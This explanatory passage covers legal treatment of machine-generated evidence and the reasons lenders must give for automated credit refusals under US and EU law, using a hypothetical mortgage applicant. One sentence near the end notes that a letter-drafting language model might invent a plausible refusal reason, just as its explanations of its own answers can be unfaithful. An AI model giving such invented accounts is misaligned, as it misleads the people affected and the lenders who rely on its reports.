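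The hearsay rule wouldn't stop Lucie from using the website chatbot's sentence about the fee. She would offer it to prove that the bank's website displayed it and that she relied on it, not that the bank waives the fee, so it wouldn't be hearsay even if an employee had typed it.

In People v. Wakefield (2022), New York's highest court considered whether a program's output is anyone's statement. A jury had convicted John Wakefield of murder after hearing results from TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixtures of DNA. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which in this case was how many times more probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the mixture than if he didn't. For some samples the ratio was in the billions. The Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Wakefield's lawyers argued that the program's source code was in effect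 such a witness, and that they couldn't confront it without seeing it.

A lower appeals court had held in 2019 that Mark Perlin, who created TrueAllele, made the statement, not the code. It left open the possibility that an artificial intelligence might count as making a statement in another case. The highest court upheld the conviction and found no violation of Wakefield's right, because Perlin had testified and the defence could question him.

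Treating the program's author as the speaker gives the defence somebody to cross-examine, and Perlin did vouch for the results in court. But he hadn't chosen the ratios, and he couldn't report a mistake in the code that he had never noticed, any more than Wakefield's lawyers could. The approach would work even less well for SmartCredit. Its designers could testify about the data, the target and the error measure, but nobody wrote its weights, and the designers couldn't explain under questioning exactly how those weights led to Lucie's score.

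If a machine's output isn't anyone's statement, courts need another way to keep out bad evidence. When a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would hold it to the standard that already applies to experts, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt. A committee of the federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025, and public comment ended in February 2026. The rule isn't in force and could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest. The remaining stages include approval by the Supreme Court and a chance for Congress to block it.

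Under Rule 707, a court would assess the output's reliability, not anyone's intent. For Lucie's 40%, the bank would have to produce the records of its 1,000 borrowers and show that the rate among people with both problems still held when she applied. That could be difficult, because the bank stopped lending to such people once it began using the model.

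## Writing and reading the reasons given for an automated decision

Lucie can get a statement from her bank without taking it to court. American law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, and EU law gives people a right to an explanation of many automated decisions about them. Under either law, the bank may have to send her a letter giving its reasons, known here as a notice of reasons.

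### What the letter testifies to

The model can compute 40%, and another program can compute "late payments: 20 points", without anyone telling Lucie anything. The letter is testimony, even by the narrow definitions that exclude scores, because the bank writes it, addresses it to her and offers its word as a reason to believe what the letter says. It is still testimony if software assembles it from stock phrases and no employee reads it before it goes out, because the bank chose the phrases and decided when to use them, as it did with "Your card has expired". If a language model composes the letter freely, the bank has chosen much less, but it adopts the text by sending it under its own name in reply to her application.

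The letter is about how the bank reached its decision. "We refused your application because of your low income and late payments" is true if the decision depended on those two facts, whether Lucie later repays a loan from another bank in full or defaults on it. So neither she nor the bank can use evidence of how reliable she is to show whether the letter is true.

In the letter, the bank also makes no claim about what the model's designers wanted. If another firm built the model, the bank may not know what they wanted. Even if the bank built it, the letter can be accurate about the late payments without anybody wanting to penalise them. If the bank adds further claims, such as that Lucie's risk is 40%, it has to answer for those too.

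### What American lenders have to tell people

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is the main American law against discrimination in lending. Under Regulation B, which implements it, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give its reasons or tell the applicant that they have a right to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender can't just cite its internal policies or write that the applicant's score was too low.

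The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for Regulation B and publishes the official commentary on it. Under the commentary's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. This applies even to a factor such as "age of automobile", whose connection to creditworthiness may not be clear to the applicant. If SmartCredit marked Lucie down mainly for the French film fans she follows, an American bank would have to tell her so.

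But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It also doesn't have to list every reason, since more than four are unlikely to help, according to the commentary. A letter to Lucie that gave only "late payments" and "income" as reasons would therefore probably be lawful. She could check her payment record, but she wouldn't know whether her income was too low or the bank had failed to verify it, or whether a better-paid job would have been enough.

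The CFPB gave separate guidance on complex models in two circulars, which it withdrew on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported that the first told lenders they couldn't excuse a missing explanation by calling their technology "too complicated or opaque to understand". The second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), said that lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist of reasons in the agency's sample forms if those reasons were inaccurate.

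The withdrawal probably changed less than it seems to have. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2025) points out that such guidance never had the force of law and that courts can still find its reasoning persuasive. The requirement to describe the factors actually scored is in the commentary, which the CFPB hasn't withdrawn, so a lender that can't identify those factors still can't meet it.

*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column in a mortgage trade magazine, reports that the CFPB issued "Circular 2026-03" on complex algorithms on 5 May 2026. The circular's number and contents are suspiciously close to those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so a lender should confirm with the CFPB that Circular 2026-03 exists before citing it.

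Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. The law firm Cooley, in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, lists three main changes, none of them to the notice rules. But one affects what an applicant can do with a notice. The CFPB removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because it harmed one group more than others, whatever the lender intended. Evidence of intent therefore matters more now, and the list of factors in a notice provides very little of it.

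### Who has to explain a score in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated decisions through rights over personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company relying on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person express their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

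These rules are awkward to apply when one company computes the score and another refuses the loan. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

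The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that computing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The CJEU was worried that if the bank alone counted as making a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain anything, and the bank generally couldn't explain the score because it didn't have the information.

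The court looked at how the score affected people and who could explain it, and didn't need to find that SCHUFA had asserted anything about the applicant. If Lucie's bank had bought her score from an agency and followed it almost automatically, she could ask the agency for the explanation, even though the bank refused her. In the United States, she would ask the bank. A separate law there requires lenders to disclose the key factors that lowered a credit score they used, but according to the CFPB's commentary, this list doesn't replace the lender's own reasons for refusing.

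*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and gave her a score indicating that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was incorrect, since the real assessment had led to the refusal.

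An expert appointed by that court wanted the agency to disclose the formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data got the same value. So that CK could verify all this, the expert also wanted a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The CJEU instead held that people are entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a form they can understand. A company must provide this explanation even if its system is complex. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, but it may be enough to tell someone how much their data would have had to differ to change the result.

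Lucie may understand an explanation without being able to check it. Most customers would have struggled to follow the expert's list, but somebody could have used it to show that the agency had said something false. A customer given a plain-language explanation has to take the company's word for it. The ruling partly makes up for this by requiring a company that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data to show them to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

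Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds another right: people can ask for an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer makes based on a high-risk AI system's output. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide from Agent Liability EU, stresses that the deployer, not the company that built the model, must give the explanation. The right could help a loan applicant even when a loan officer makes the final decision, because Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

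The date from which Lucie could use this right is less clear. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended list of exceptions, which doesn't mention Article 86. But in July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the sections of the Act that classify and regulate high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. Lucie could argue that Article 86 already applies, and her bank could reply that no system legally counts as high-risk yet. Until a court settles the point, she would do better to rely on the GDPR.

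### How a true fact about the model becomes a false reason

To write Lucie's letter, the bank could choose a baseline, compute attributions for her 40%, translate the largest attributions into standard reasons, and turn those reasons into sentences. The bank can go wrong at any of these stages, even if nobody intends to mislead her.

The first danger is explaining something that didn't cause the refusal. Suppose that a week after refusing Lucie, the bank switches to the model that also uses job history, and only then runs its explanation software. The bank would be explaining a figure of 20%, which would have got her the mortgage. It would make a similar mistake if it explained her score when the score had passed and a loan officer had turned her down after reading her file. The CFPB's commentary requires the reasons to come from the part of the process that the applicant failed, even if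 both parts considered the same factors.

A subtler mistake is to explain the score when Lucie asked about the refusal. Her score is 30 points higher than that of an applicant with neither problem, and her late payments account for 20 of those points and her low income for 10. But if we count a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0 and divide the refusal between the two problems in the same way, each gets exactly half, because neither would have led to a refusal without the other. So it would be a mistake to write that the bank refused her mainly because of the late payments, even though they raised her score more.

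The choice of baseline can change which reason comes first. The CFPB's commentary accepts two methods for selecting reasons from a scoring system. One compares the applicant, factor by factor, with applicants who only just passed, and the other with all applicants. The four-group model doesn't score its factors separately, but attributions can be used instead. The applicants who only just passed are those with late payments but not low income, at 25%. Compared with them, Lucie's income accounts for the whole difference, but compared with all applicants, her late payments account for more than twice as much as her income.

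So two banks with the same model could follow the commentary and give Lucie different main reasons. A bank using the first method might leave out her late payments. That would probably break the rule against omitting a principal reason, because she would have got the mortgage if she had paid on time. The first method works better for systems with dozens of factors, where people who only just passed have many different combinations of problems. The commentary doesn't require lenders to tell applicants which comparison they made, but without that information Lucie can't tell what "main reason" means.

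Next, the bank has to translate the model's inputs into reason codes, standard phrases that each stand for one or more inputs. Suppose the closest phrase on its list to "low income" is "income insufficient for the amount requested". Lucie would reasonably apply again for a smaller mortgage, and the bank would refuse her again because the model doesn't use the size of the loan. Appendix C to Regulation B warns lenders against ticking the closest reason on a form. If a lender counts only references from banks, it must write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would suggest that a reference from a finance company might help.

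Large models make this step harder. Suppose SmartCredit's late-payment entry lowered Lucie's score by 8 points, while 200 accounts she follows on Twitter lowered it by 0.1 points each. If the bank ranks its inputs one by one, late payments come first and the accounts look trivial, but together the accounts lowered her score by 20 points. A letter that named only the late payments would leave out what lowered her score most, even though the software had ranked every input correctly. The bank has to decide which inputs belong together before it can know its main reasons.

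Finally, the person or program that writes the letter can easily turn a code for late payments into "we were concerned about your attitude to debt", even though nobody had that concern. A language model that drafts friendlier letters might add a plausible reason of its own, such as too short a time in her job, for the same reason that its explanations of its own answers can be unfaithful. Before sending a letter, the bank should check every factual claim in it against a record of which inputs the predictive model used and how its output changes when they change.

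### Three letters to Lucie

Each of the following letters is a reply to the same application. The first sounds the most human:

> We are sorry that we can't offer you a mortgage. As a responsible lender, we want our customers to be comfortable with their repayments. We felt that you have not yet shown the commitment to managing money that owning a home demands.

Software compared 40% with 30%, and nobody at the bank formed a view of Lucie's commitment. She might respond with a reference from her landlord or a description of her careful budgeting, but neither would affect the model's output. The letter also gives her no fact to correct. It would fail the American test because it names no factor the model scored, and the European one because it doesn't describe the procedure the bank applied. The bank may well have had a good reason to refuse her, but it hasn't told her what that was.

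The second letter contains nothing false:

> Model output: 0.400. Threshold: 0.300. Mean output: 0.155. Contributions: LATE_PAY +0.168, LOW_INC +0.077.

The letter at least tells Lucie which two inputs to check. But she will probably work out that without the low income her figure would have been 0.323, still above the threshold, and conclude that a better-paid job wouldn't have helped. In fact it would have got her the mortgage. The bank knows that she can't simply subtract one contribution from the total, but she doesn't. The letter is also the sort of technical recital that the CJEU considered inadequate.

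For the third letter, suppose that the model counts an income below £30,000 as low, that Lucie earns £27,000, and that the bank has recorded three late payments.

> We have declined your mortgage application. Our computer model put your risk of default at 40%, because 40 of 100 past borrowers in your position defaulted, and we decline every application at 30% or above. The model used only two facts about you: your income of £27,000, which it counts as low because it is under £30,000, and your three late credit card payments in 2025. It did not use, for example, how long you have been in your job. An applicant with neither a low income nor late payments would have a figure of 10%. Your figure would have been 25% with an income of £30,000 or more, and 15% with no late payments. Your late payments therefore raised it more than your income did, but neither alone would have led us to decline you.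 If any of these facts are wrong, or you want us to consider something the model left out, you can call our lending team, who will review your application and can change the decision.

Lucie can check the income against her payslips and the late payments against her bank statements, and she knows that correcting an error in either could get her the mortgage. She can see that the bank hasn't considered her five years in the same job, and she knows whom to ask to consider it. The letter contains no claims about her character or the designers' intentions. It contains no defence of the 30% threshold either, but it includes the figures she needs if she wants to object that 60 of those 100 borrowers repaid.

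The letter goes well beyond what American law requires. It also fits the CJEU's suggestion of telling people how different data would have changed the result. A bank can ask for payslips if it worries that applicants who know about the £30,000 limit will exaggerate their incomes. Under the GDPR, the bank would have to put any trade-secret argument to a regulator or court, which might let it leave out some details.

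When the bank tells Lucie what would have changed the result, it is describing a past decision, not promising a future one. If she finds a better-paid job and applies again next year, the bank could still refuse her because it has since refitted the model or lowered its threshold. Without a warning, she could reasonably feel misled even though the letter was true, so the bank should add a sentence explaining that its model and threshold may change.

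A letter like this would be harder to write for SmartCredit. The four-group model has only two inputs, so the bank can list every change that would have helped Lucie. With SmartCredit, her file has 100,000 entries, so the bank could try changing about 5 billion different pairs, and many of those changes might have got her the mortgage. The bank could truthfully tell her that she would have got it if she had followed different people on Twitter, or if she had paid off a credit card. It has to choose which changes to mention, and it could choose to leave out the Twitter accounts. It should report changes to whatever counted most against her, as well as changes she could realistically make.

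Even a clear and detailed letter can be false, as CK's case suggests. Lucie can't run the bank's model, so unless the bank lets her try altered applications on its website, she has to trust what it tells her about the 25% and the 15%. A regulator could check both figures in minutes by running the altered applications through the model.

The bank can also test whether people understand its letters before it sends any. It could show each version to a group of customers and ask them to predict the decision for an applicant who is like Lucie but has a better-paid job. Readers who took the second letter's figures at face value would predict another refusal, and the bank would learn that the letter had misled them even though it contained no false statements. Researchers have used a similar test to see whether language models' explanations help people predict what the models will do.
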